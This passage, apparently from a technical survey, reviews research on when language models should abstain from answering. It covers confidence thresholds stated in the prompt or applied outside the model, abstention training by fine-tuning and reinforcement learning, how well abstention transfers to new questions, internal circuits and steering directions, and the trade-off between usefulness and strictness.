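The models may have failed because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon gave a model a prompt containing its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the rule, then asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9.

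Moon measured how much changing the threshold affected the decision in cases like this one, and subtracted the effect in cases where the change should make no difference, such as when the probability is 20%. The resulting score is 1 for a model that follows the rule perfectly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

This is good evidence that poor self-knowledge isn't the only problem, though it isn't conclusive for every model, because Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to the supplied probability. When Moon removed the question and the answer, leaving only the numbers and the rule, the average rose to 0.182, so the models applied the rule somewhat better in the abstract than to their own answers.

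Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better with a supplied probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide about their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Moon's alternative leaves the comparison with the threshold t to software, which can do it easily. One prompt instructs the model never to abstain, and a second obtains P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Software corrects this estimate using questions with known answers and releases the answer only if the result is above t, so raising t can never increase coverage.

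The next table compares this with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints, with the scores converted to the penalty scale:

| Threshold and penalty | "I abstain" line: answered, score | External threshold: answered, score |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5, L = 1 | 7%, 0.05 | 46%, 0.18 |
| t = 0.75, L = 3 | 9%, 0.03 | 17%, 0.05 |
| t = 0.9, L = 9 | 8%, −0.05 | 4%, 0.01 |

At t = 0.5 the external threshold was clearly better for all 12 checkpoints. Its advantage came mainly from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear sign that it was better at choosing which ones to answer. At t = 0.75 the difference could be due to chance. At t = 0.9, changing the grades of about three replies per checkpoint would erase the difference.

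Moon had corrected the probabilities using questions from the same collections as the test. The method failed when the correction came from TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA. At t = 0.75 it answered 29% of the questions, and judging by the scores, only about half of those answers were right. It did worse than both the "I abstain" line and abstaining every time. With the two collections swapped, it was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5.

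The correction also needs enough labelled questions. In a separate test on OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, the external threshold scored below zero when the correction used 100 labelled questions and slightly above zero when it used 200. It scored −0.89 with uncorrected P(True).

### Training a model to follow the threshold

In one experiment, training a model to follow stated thresholds did not make it follow them reliably. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on prompts that stated thresholds (t) of 0.5 and 0.9, with target replies that answered only when the corrected probability was above the threshold. The trained model answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, a threshold it had not seen, where it should have answered more. At t = 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that to more than 90%.

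A second version, trained on four thresholds, did better. It answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it almost never failed Moon's second check. The request for a short reply still removed nearly all of its caution.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared training Qwen3-14B against filtering its answers. The training approach used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several replies and training favours those that score best. The filtering approach left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy of it as a selector, which estimates whether a given answer is correct. Software then corrected the selector's estimates on 500 further questions and compared them with the threshold.

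The results below come from 200 TriviaQA questions. Each cell gives the share of questions answered, then the error rate among those answers. The trained model is the variant trained on each question at three thresholds, with a penalty that matched the threshold.

| Threshold | Break-even error rate | Untrained model, threshold in prompt | Trained model, threshold in prompt | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
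| 0.60 | 40% | 78%, 44% | 30%, 27% | 46%, 16% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 78%, 44% | 30%, 28% | 34%, 11% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 76%, 43% | 27%, 24% | 10%, 2% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 75%, 43% | 25%, 25% | 1%, 0% |

The threshold had almost no effect on the untrained model. Training made the model abstain far more often, but about equally often at every threshold, so its error rate was acceptable at 0.60 and much too high at 0.90. Only the selector varied the share of questions it answered enough to keep its error rate below the break-even rate at every threshold.

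Terven and colleagues point out a weakness in the reward that may have contributed. At threshold t, a correct answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. Training compared eight replies to the same question with one another. When all eight were answers, the gap between a right and a wrong one was 1 at every threshold, so the model learned nothing about the penalty for errors. It got that information only when some replies abstained and others didn't. Consistent with this, a variant trained with a fixed penalty responded to the stated threshold about as much as the one whose penalty varied with it.

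On a larger set of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector also beat a simpler filter based on the original model's corrected P(True). The selector answered 30.9% of questions with a 14.5% error rate, while the filter answered 20.2% with a 23.0% error rate. The real error rates are probably lower, because the automatic grading rejected some valid answers. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google users, no method did better than abstaining on every question.

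These two studies tried only a few ways of training, and other results are more encouraging. Moon's training raised Qwen2.5 7B's score at t = 0.75 from −0.05 to 0.09, although that threshold was absent from the training. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each penalty. At high penalties, those models beat an external threshold. Training separate models could suit an operator who needs only one or two settings, but not one who wants to let users choose any value.

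### What small models say about frontier ones

Moon's main finding, that the value of t made almost no difference, should not be applied to frontier models. The four frontier models in the *Nature* test abstained more at 0.9 than at 0.75, while the small models that Moon tried on similar questions did not detectably do so. The small models also knew much less, answering between 6% and 11% of the questions correctly without a stated rule, while the frontier models answered between 37% and 71% correctly on the full SimpleQA set. In three families of open models, the larger version responded more strongly to a supplied probability. OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters scored 0.33 at t = 0.75 with only the rule in the prompt, while the smaller checkpoints all scored below zero.

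Like the small models, the frontier models scored below zero without help at penalties of 3 and 9, so they responded to the threshold but did not follow it. These four models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Moon's method generalizes more readily than the results. A vendor could report that a strict setting makes its model decline three times as many questions, when the whole effect could come from a line in the prompt that permits "I don't know" as a reply. Changing only the threshold and keeping the rest of the wording fixed would test this.

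### Users rarely state a threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that real prompts seldom contain a confidence threshold, so a model could do well with open rubrics and still guess freely in ordinary conversation. They suggest tests that don't state the rule but score mistakes according to context, to see whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift, and overstating that capacity is worse than understating it. Somebody would have to put numbers on these harms, and people would disagree about them.

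The objection is weaker against a strict mode, because an operator can fix t once and have software add it to every prompt. If users do get a choice, they could choose between "I will check this" and "I will act on this unchecked" instead of setting a number, and the software would translate these options into thresholds such as 0.5 and 0.9.

### In the prompt or outside the model

Stating a confidence threshold in the prompt costs almost nothing, works with any hosted model and needs no labelled questions, but no experiment here found a model that reliably followed the threshold. A threshold applied outside the model is always enforced, but the confidence estimate it relies on can be wrong. It also needs extra computation and at least a few hundred labelled questions, and it can do worse than the prompt if those questions differ from the ones users ask. The evidence favours the external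 threshold when an operator has suitable questions. Otherwise, a prompt that specifies the abstention reply may be safer when wrong answers carry a high penalty, because the model then answers so few questions.

An operator can also combine the stated rule with the consistency check, as Kalai and colleagues did. According to Moon, an earlier study by Wu and others found that frontier models made better choices when the prompt separated answering, estimating confidence and weighing the stakes. Software can take over the last step and compare the confidence estimate with the threshold t exactly.

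Operators should test whichever design they choose on the same labelled questions at several thresholds before offering the setting to users. Coverage should fall as the threshold t rises, and the error rate among the answers should stay below 1 − t at each setting. If coverage is the same at 0.5 and 0.9, a user who picks 0.9 gets no extra protection.

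## Whether abstention learned on some questions carries over to others

Users ask a strict mode different questions from the ones operators tested it on. With Moon's external threshold, a correction fitted on TriviaQA failed on PopQA, although both collections consist of short factual questions. Abstention learned in training may also fail to carry over, so a model that has learned to decline some medical questions may still invent an answer about a contract.

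### What "generalises" can mean

Researchers use "generalises" for several kinds of change, and a model can handle one but not another. Suppose a developer has trained an assistant to abstain when an employment contract doesn't state the notice period.

| What changes | A new case |
|---|---|
| The subject | A medicine leaflet that leaves out the dose |
| The reason for not answering | A question about when the company doubled the notice period, which it never did |
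| The wording of the prompt | The original question, plus a request for a short reply |
| The difficulty | A contract that spreads the rule over three clauses, one of them missing |

Researchers can measure whether abstention training carried over to new questions by comparing how often the model abstains when it should with how often it abstains when it should answer. If these rates are 60% and 20%, the gap is 40 points. This gap is a better measure than the overall abstention rate, which would also rise if the model declined everything. A model that abstains at random has a gap of zero at any abstention rate.

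### Why a question may have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 collections with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and sorts the reasons for abstaining into six groups. The table adds a seventh group for facts that people know but the model hasn't learned.

| Reason | Example | Same for every model? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | Who will win the World Cup in 2050? | Yes |
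| Missing context | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kg, if nobody gives its weight? | Yes |
| Unclear intent | When did *Casino Royale* come out? (There are several films.) | Yes |
| False premise | When did the company double its notice period? | Yes |
| Subjective | Is three months a fair notice period? | Yes |
| Out of date | Who runs the company now? | No, it depends on when training ended |
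| Unknown to this model | When was a little-known author born? | No, it depends on what the model learned |

A person can label the question about the dog once for all models, but has to check each model before labeling the author's birthday "unknown" for it.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

R-Tuning, a method that Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this checking automatically. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used a version with three steps:

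1. The model answers the training questions.
2. Software compares its answers with the key. Where the model was wrong, "I don't know" replaces the correct answer as the training target.
3. The model trains on the result.

The labels fit only the model that produced them. On medical exam questions, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B got 53.2% wrong and Qwen3 4B got 32.5% wrong, so Qwen must have correctly answered at least 38.9% of the questions that Granite got wrong. Qwen would learn to withhold correct answers if trained on Granite's labels. Training Granite on Qwen's labels could be worse, because it would teach Granite to make up answers to questions it can't answer correctly.

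Even labels from the right model contain mistakes. The exam questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing would guess about a quarter of them correctly, and R-Tuning would label those questions as known.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning needs no list of unknown questions, because software scores whatever the model replies. Jha and colleagues gave a correct answer 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" a value r, which they varied. As with the reject rule, answering pays only when the probability p of being correct is high enough:

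p > (1 + r) / 2

Each result below gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining (r) | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49, 51, 0 | 61, 39, 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46, 46, 7 | 60, 33, 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15, 6, 78 | 56, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10, 41 |

At r = −0.5, a blind guess among four options scores as well on average as abstaining, so abstaining had no advantage and neither model did it. At r = 0.3, Qwen abstained mostly on questions it was more likely to get wrong. Its selective risk (the error rate on questions it answered) was 18%, compared with 29% for the untrained model with an "I don't know" option.

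Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining within a narrow range of rewards. A model that couldn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones would switch all at once, when the break-even point passed its average accuracy. Granite's switch would then come at about r = −0.06. Its results came close to this pattern, although about 70% of the few answers it still gave at r = 0 were correct. The test had only around 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

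Reinforcement learning also can't reward a reply that the model never gives. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of mathematics problems before training, and on none after training with rewards alone. Jha and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning first, either with R-Tuning or by replacing a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know".

On the medical questions at r = −0.25, the version with random labels abstained 21% of the time, compared with 8% for R-Tuning and 7% for rewards alone. But about half the answers each version gave were wrong, the same as before training. The random labels made the model abstain more often without making it any better at choosing which questions to decline.

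The mathematics results, which the paper also presents as generalisation, come from models trained on mathematics. They therefore don't show whether a model trained to abstain on medical questions would abstain sensibly in mathematics.

### A new subject

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a model on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on a mixture of those and five other collections. When the model used its own probabilities to decide which questions to answer, it could answer only 48% of them while keeping 80% of its answers correct, because it was overconfident on unfamiliar material. A separate program that predicted the model's mistakes raised this to 56%. Training the program on the model's mistakes on one unfamiliar collection helped even when the test used a different one.

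The R-Tuning team later reported that abstention carried over to other tasks. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results in *When Silence Is Golden*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, whose questions depend on dates. One asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, and GPT-4o named a husband although she was unmarried then. After training on the easier half of TimeQA, the models took SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that included 1,531 questions whose passages lacked the answer.

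| Model | Training on TimeQA | Correct abstentions | Wrong abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| 1.5B | Fine-tuning | 1,052 | 665 |
| 1.5B | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 11 | 4 |
| 7B | None | 193 | 19 |
| 7B | Fine-tuning | 1,062 | 330 |

Fine-tuning made the larger model abstain much more often, mostly on questions it should decline. The smaller model had been declining far too many questions, and fine-tuning reduced both its correct and its wrong abstentions. Zhou and colleagues describe the gain in correct abstentions as consistent across both sizes, which doesn't match the smaller model's result on SQuAD. On the multiple-choice tests HellaSwag and MMLU, no version declined more than 18% of the unanswerable questions.

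Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention on SQuAD, perhaps partly because of the reward. The main version gave 2 points for an exactly correct answer, 1 for a correct abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model estimates a 60% chance that a question has no answer and a 35% chance that its own answer is right. Answering earns 0.70 points on average and abstaining earns 0.60, so the reward favours answering a question that probably has no answer. Only 12.4% of the easy training questions were unanswerable, so the model also had few chances to learn when to abstain. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the model abstained on every question.

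### Abstain-R1

The most encouraging evidence comes from Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples from parts of AbstentionBench, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. One of the unanswerable problems is to find x² + y, with y left undefined.

The model earned 0.3 points for answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable problem, and another 0.7 for correctly naming what was missing. On an answerable problem, it earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for "I don't know". Over-abstention was 20.4% with this penalty and 36.2% without it.

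The table gives results before and after training. The gap is the difference between the two abstention rates.

| Questions | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it should answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same types as in training | 9.4% → 68.1% | 18.8% → 20.4% | −9 → 48 |
| PopQA (general facts) | 35.8% → 60.6% | 8.6% → 12.0% | 27 → 49 |
| Carnatic music (South Indian classical) | 39.7% → 45.5% | 35.4% → 38.9% | 4 → 7 |
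| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% | 10 → 12 |
| SelfAware (questions nobody can settle) | 82.3% → 91.4% | Not reported | Unknown |

The PopQA result is real transfer to a new collection, since the gap between correct abstention and over-abstention grew by 21 points. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's caution also carried over to Carnatic music, a subject it wasn't trained on. But correct abstention rose by 5.8 points there and over-abstention by 3.5, so most of the change was a general reluctance to answer. The model hardly changed on MMLU.

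The SelfAware figure is hard to interpret without the matching rate for answerable questions. SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which include ones about the future and ones without scientific consensus, also resemble the "known unknowns" in the training data. The dataset therefore mainly tests whether abstention carries over to new questions, rather than to a new reason for abstaining.

### A new reason for not answering

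Kirichenko and colleagues found that models' abstention rates differed widely between kinds of unanswerable question, which suggests that abstention isn't a single skill. Models abstained almost perfectly on a set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical cases with details missing. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on some false-premise questions but not overall. The 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 had nearly the same average abstention rate, even though the larger versions know more and are more capable.

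Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested more directly whether abstention learned for one reason carries over to another. They estimated each training example's influence to find the 2.5% most relevant to two reasons for abstaining, "nobody knows" and "false premise". They then replaced those examples' answers with abstentions and retrained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

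Abstention rose most for the two reasons targeted in training and much less for subjective questions and missing context. Replacing the answers in randomly chosen examples spread the effect more evenly across reasons. Training a model to abstain on questions with false premises is therefore unlikely to help much when a document leaves out information needed for an answer.

### New wordings and harder questions

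In Moon's experiments, asking a trained model to keep its reply short removed most of its caution. Examples in the prompt can make a model more cautious. Liang and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen2.5 3B five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable. Its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, not far below the 68.1% that training achieved, although over-abstention also rose, from 18.8% to 23.2%. The model evidently already had much of the ability to abstain and needed a prompt that brought it out.

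Transfer between easy and hard questions also depends on the direction. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on TimeQA questions. After training on easy questions, the model got 29.8% of the hard ones exactly right, slightly more than the 26.7% it got after training on hard questions. After training on hard questions, it got 27.9% of the easy ones right, compared with 42.7% after training on easy questions. These scores cover the whole test, not just abstention. When the researchers measured abstention separately, they found that training on easy questions had improved it on similar questions, but training on hard questions had made the model answer when it should have declined.

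### What reasoning training does

Reasoning training can reduce abstention, even though reasoning step by step should make a model more likely to detect that the dog's weight is missing. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. They often invented the missing detail, or expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. A larger reasoning budget raised accuracy on reasoning tasks but generally reduced abstention further.

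The likely cause is that every problem in this training has an answer. Liang and colleagues tested this by leaving unanswerable questions out of their own training. The model's accuracy on answerable questions rose to 67.5%, but it abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable ones, less often than before training.

Newer reasoning models don't necessarily have the same weakness. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions in the test by Kalai and colleagues, and RefusalBench found that a longer reasoning budget made almost no difference to Claude 4 Sonnet. The 24% figure comes from two open models from early 2025, whose responses were graded by a small model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

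### The commit-abstain circuit

When a reasoning model expresses doubt but answers anyway, the problem may lie in how it acts on the doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues this about reasoning models, whose internal states distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems even when their replies don't.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the mechanism in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of a reply, they compared the model's scores for words that begin an answer with its scores for words that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure":

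Δ = highest answer score − highest abstention score

A positive Δ indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign matched what the model did next in 97.6% of cases. Δ also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers looked for the parts of the model responsible by attaching an adjustable gate to each one and training the gates to widen the difference in Δ between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another. A part promotes answering if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Typically about 5% of the parts fell into either group.

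The parts of the model that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention in later ones. By the time the later parts act, the model already leans strongly towards answering. Strengthening the answering parts tenfold almost eliminated over-abstention, but strengthening the abstaining parts a thousandfold still left the model answering many questions it should have declined.

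A small classifier that used only these parts chose between answering and abstaining more accurately than the model itself. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ, and reduced over-abstention from 32% to 13%.

The researchers then applied the classifier to two new collections without retraining it, and added two larger models. Average accuracy rose from 87% to 92% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, and from 67% to 76% on SelfAware. All twelve models improved on both collections. This is the best evidence here that models carry some general information about whether a question has an answer, although the average gain was about half as large as on familiar collections. The classifier detects only unanswerable questions, so it wouldn't catch a date that the model misremembers.

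### Directions that control abstention

Two studies from November 2026 tried to change abstention by adding a fixed pattern, or direction, to a model's activations. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, asked whether different reasons for declining use the same direction. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in that reason:

- **Ambiguity:** a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without "2006".
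- **Missing knowledge:** a question about who wrote a novel, naming either *Pride and Prejudice* or an invented title.
- **Harm:** a request for instructions, either for picking a lock or for planning meals. Declining here is a safety refusal.

For each reason, the direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sides of the pairs. Adding it in the middle layers of Qwen3 4B could make the model decline more, and subtracting it made it decline less.

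The directions overlapped only slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is probably not due to chance.

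Changing the ambiguity direction also affected abstention on unknown facts but not safety refusals, while changing either of the other two directions affected all three behaviours. In one example, the model at first declined to say who played an invented film role, but subtracting the harm direction made it name an invented actress. Itai and colleagues tested two small models, on questions built the same way as those that produced the directions, so it is unknown whether the directions work on other kinds of question.

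Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested other kinds of questions in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. They combined directions from missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises into a single direction, then applied it unchanged to four new sets of 50 prompts in three models.

| Prompts | Abstention before | Abstention after |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective questions | 20–24% | 92–98% |
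| Ambiguous questions | 0–14% | 88–92% |
| Recent or fast-changing facts | 2–44% | 94–96% |
| Small talk | 8–14% | 64–90% |

The direction carried over to all of the first three sets, where abstaining was appropriate. But it also made the models withhold replies to small talk. Greeted with "Hey man, what's up?", Llama 3.1 replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. Lim and colleagues suggest that the direction captures withholding in general. A push this strong may also override distinctions that the model would normally make, so we learn more from the test about the direction than about how an unmodified model decides.

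### A sense of not knowing or a habit of withholding

The evidence fits a mixture of two effects, in which training gives a model a general sense of not knowing and also teaches it a style of withholding. The first effect alone should raise abstention on new questions only where the model lacks an answer, while the second alone should raise it by similar amounts everywhere. In the terms of selective prediction, a model has some ability to rank questions by whether it can answer them, and a separate general readiness to decline, which works like a threshold.

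Training easily changes a model's threshold for abstaining, and the change spreads to other questions whether or not it is appropriate there. Random "I don't know" labels made Granite decline more often without improving its choice of which questions to decline, and rewards on TimeQA made a model answer nearly every question on SQuAD. The model's ranking of which questions to decline first is harder to improve, though it did improve on PopQA with Abstain-R1. The circuit classifier shows that this ranking contains useful information about unfamiliar questions. But the ranking seems to combine several partly separate signals, because training on false premises did little for missing context and the directions for different reasons to abstain barely overlap.

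This favours reading the signal with separate software, as the circuit classifier does, over training the model to act on it. The operator can then set the threshold without retraining the model. Customers of a hosted model usually can't see its activations, so they have to test its replies. Their test should include questions that are unanswerable for each of the reasons their users are likely to meet, each paired with a nearly identical answerable question. If abstention rises equally on both kinds of question, the model has only become less likely to answer questions in general.

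## What is lost when a mode is strict

A model that becomes less likely to answer in general withholds correct answers along with wrong ones. A strict mode can also answer every question and still give the user less. The employee with the contract could meet any of these losses:

| What is lost | Example | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The system declines, although clause 14 gives the notice period | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
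| Synthesis | The system quotes clause 14 and schedule 2 but doesn't explain how they fit together | Readers' ratings of usefulness |
| Variety | Every request for a resignation letter produces nearly the same letter | Number of different acceptable replies to one request |
| Time and money | The system calls the model four times to answer once | Seconds and tokens per answer, plus the reader's checking time |

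### Correct answers lost per error avoided

Coverage alone doesn't show what a mode costs, since the system might have got every declined question wrong. Suppose a mode withholds c correct answers and w wrong ones. If a wrong answer costs L points, as in the reject rule, the total score changes by

w × L − c

The mode is therefore worth using when L exceeds c/w. The ratio also shows how well the system chooses which questions to decline. If it declined at random, c/w would roughly equal the ratio of correct to wrong answers it gives without the mode.

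Results described earlier give these ratios:

| System | c/w | c/w if it declined at random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, compared with a prompt that told it to guess | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o with an option to abstain | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Self-questioning at t = 0.9 on TruthfulQA | 2.0 | 6.6 |

GPT-5-mini gave up about one correct answer for every ten errors it avoided, largely because it would have got most of the questions wrong anyway. GPT-4o was only slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. Self-questioning was much better than chance, but it gave up the most correct answers per error avoided of the three, because the models already answered most of these questions correctly. An operator who measures this loss on hard questions will underestimate it for easy ones. Conformal filters and flawed sources can also cause heavy losses of correct answers.

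### From quotation to free writing

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured what users gain and lose as answers move away from the wording of their sources. They defined five levels of freedom:

- **Extractive:** a list of passages copied from the sources.
- **Quoted:** one answer made of exact quotations and a few linking words.
- **Paraphrased:** the quotations in new words, with nothing added or left out.
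- **Entailed:** an answer that may omit details and draw conclusions, but makes no claim that the sources don't support.
- **Abstractive:** an answer that may also include claims without a source.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted version, then rewrote it to produce the three freer ones. All four versions therefore shared the same quotations, which makes the comparison fairly clean. The study also included Google's Gemini chatbot and a system in which GPT-4 answered from its training and software attached citations afterwards. Thirty-one paid annotators judged the answers to 480 questions.

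| Version | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Copied text | 236 |
| Quoted | 90% | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 89% | 60 |
| Entailed | 85% | 33 |
| Abstractive | 76% | 38 |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 43% | 34 |
| Gemini | 17% | 48 |

These percentages follow from the researchers' counts of sentences that failed. Their own average for Gemini is slightly lower, at 15%.

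Annotators found the freer versions more useful. Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness rose by over 200% from the extractive version to the GPT-4 answers with citations added afterwards. But annotators used a scale from 1 to 3, where an average can rise by at most 200%, so this figure must depend on some rescaling. In a sample of quoted answers, about 26% got less than the top rating for usefulness. For answers like these, the paraphrased version got the top rating 65% of the time and the entailed version 90%. Some of that improvement is probably chance, since answers picked for a low rating tend to do better when people rate another version.

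Quotations often fell short because they left the reader to draw the conclusion. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave four sentences about the films and their directors, while the entailed answer began with "No". Another question asked who played Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*. The quoted answer said that "she" had a recurring role as the character but never named the actress, Elaine Stritch. When users wanted an explanation for a third-grader, the quotations included words like "bicameral".

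The more useful answers were harder to check. Annotators took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for the freest answers. Failures were also harder to notice. In quoted answers, 68% of the sentences that failed had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In entailed answers, 67% had a citation that supported only part of the sentence, so the reader had to open the source to notice the problem.

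For most questions, the entailed version looks like the best compromise. It was about as useful and fluent as Gemini's answers, and far more of its sentences had full support, so Gemini's poor support doesn't seem to have benefited its users. But the annotators rated how useful an answer seemed and often couldn't tell whether it was true, so an invented detail could have raised an answer's score. Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations instead for lawyers searching case materials, who can draw their own conclusions and need to check quickly.

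The same study shows that restricting a system to sources doesn't always make it answer fewer questions. When the system had to search the web for passages, the source-bound versions failed to answer 44 of 300 questions, while GPT-4 working from its training failed to answer 4. Nearly three quarters of the 44 failures came from the search. When the researchers supplied passages known to contain the answer, the source-bound versions answered all 300 questions. In that test, GPT-4 with citations added afterwards failed on 28, mostly because the software couldn't find a source to cite, and Gemini failed on 42. An operator who loses too many answers in a sources-only mode should therefore check the search before loosening the mode.

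### Self-RAG's dial

Self-RAG, a method that Akari Asai and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets an operator adjust the balance without retraining the model. Training teaches the model to write special tokens that grade its own work. They record whether it needs to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence, and how useful the answer is. The model drafts a continuation for each passage it retrieved, and software ranks the drafts by

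score = p + w₁ × relevance + w₂ × support + w₃ × usefulness

Here p is the model's probability for the draft. The three grades come from the model's probabilities for the special tokens, and the operator sets the weights.

Suppose one draft reads "Three months, as is usual in this industry", with p = 0.6 and a support grade of 0.5. A second reads "The notice period is three months", with p = 0.3 and a support grade of 0.9. If the other grades are equal, the first draft scores higher at w₂ = 0.5 (0.85 to 0.75), but the second scores higher at w₂ = 1 (1.2 to 1.1).

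Asai and colleagues found that giving more weight to support improved citation precision but lowered a measure of fluency that compares the text with human writing. They suggest that longer, more fluent answers tend to contain more claims without full support. Software can also make support a strict requirement by discarding any draft that the model grades as unsupported. The model itself assigns these grades, so the requirement can be no more reliable than they are.

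### Valid output and variety

A system can avoid errors by giving only a narrow range of safe replies. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the extreme case of a model that always replies "I am a language model", which is true but useless.

The theory behind this starts with a game from *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024). A "language" here is any infinite set of valid strings, such as all the true sentences on some subject. A learner has a list of candidate languages but doesn't know which one is the real language, K. An opponent reveals the strings of K one by one, in any order, eventually reaching every one. After each step, the learner must produce a string that the opponent hasn't yet revealed. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to K.

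Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some learner can succeed for any list of candidates, even an infinite one, even though in most such games no learner can identify K. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains the method. The learner keeps a chain of candidates that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and picks a new string from the smallest candidate it has considered. Eventually K enters the chain and every later candidate is contained in K, so the strings the learner picks are valid, but they may come from only a small part of K.

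A simple example shows why caution narrows the output. Suppose K is either the set of all positive whole numbers or one of many restricted sets, each containing every number up to some number k but only even numbers above it. However many examples the learner has seen, k could be larger than all of them, so a large new odd number might be invalid. A learner that produces only even numbers never makes a mistake, but if K is the set of all positive whole numbers, it misses every odd number.

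Kalavasis and colleagues showed that no cleverer learner can escape this conflict in general. In their version, the examples are random draws from K, and the learner has two goals:

- **Consistency:** as the data grow, the chance that it can produce anything invalid, or repeat a training example, falls to zero.
- **Breadth:** as the data grow, the chance that it can produce every valid string it hasn't seen rises to one.

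"On the Limits of Language Generation: Trade-Offs Between Hallucination and Mode Collapse" (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies generators that learn from samples of an unknown language, defined as a set of valid strings. It proves that, for most collections of candidate languages, a large class of generators, including models that predict the next token, can't both avoid invalid strings and cover the full range of valid ones.

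Later work found that a learner can keep some breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measured breadth by density, roughly the share of K that the learner eventually produces. Earlier methods could have a density of zero, but theirs always has a density above zero. In a second 2025 paper, they raised the guaranteed density to one half, the best possible constant. Even with this overall density, a learner can leave large gaps in particular parts of K. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) continues the work on how broad a valid generator can be.

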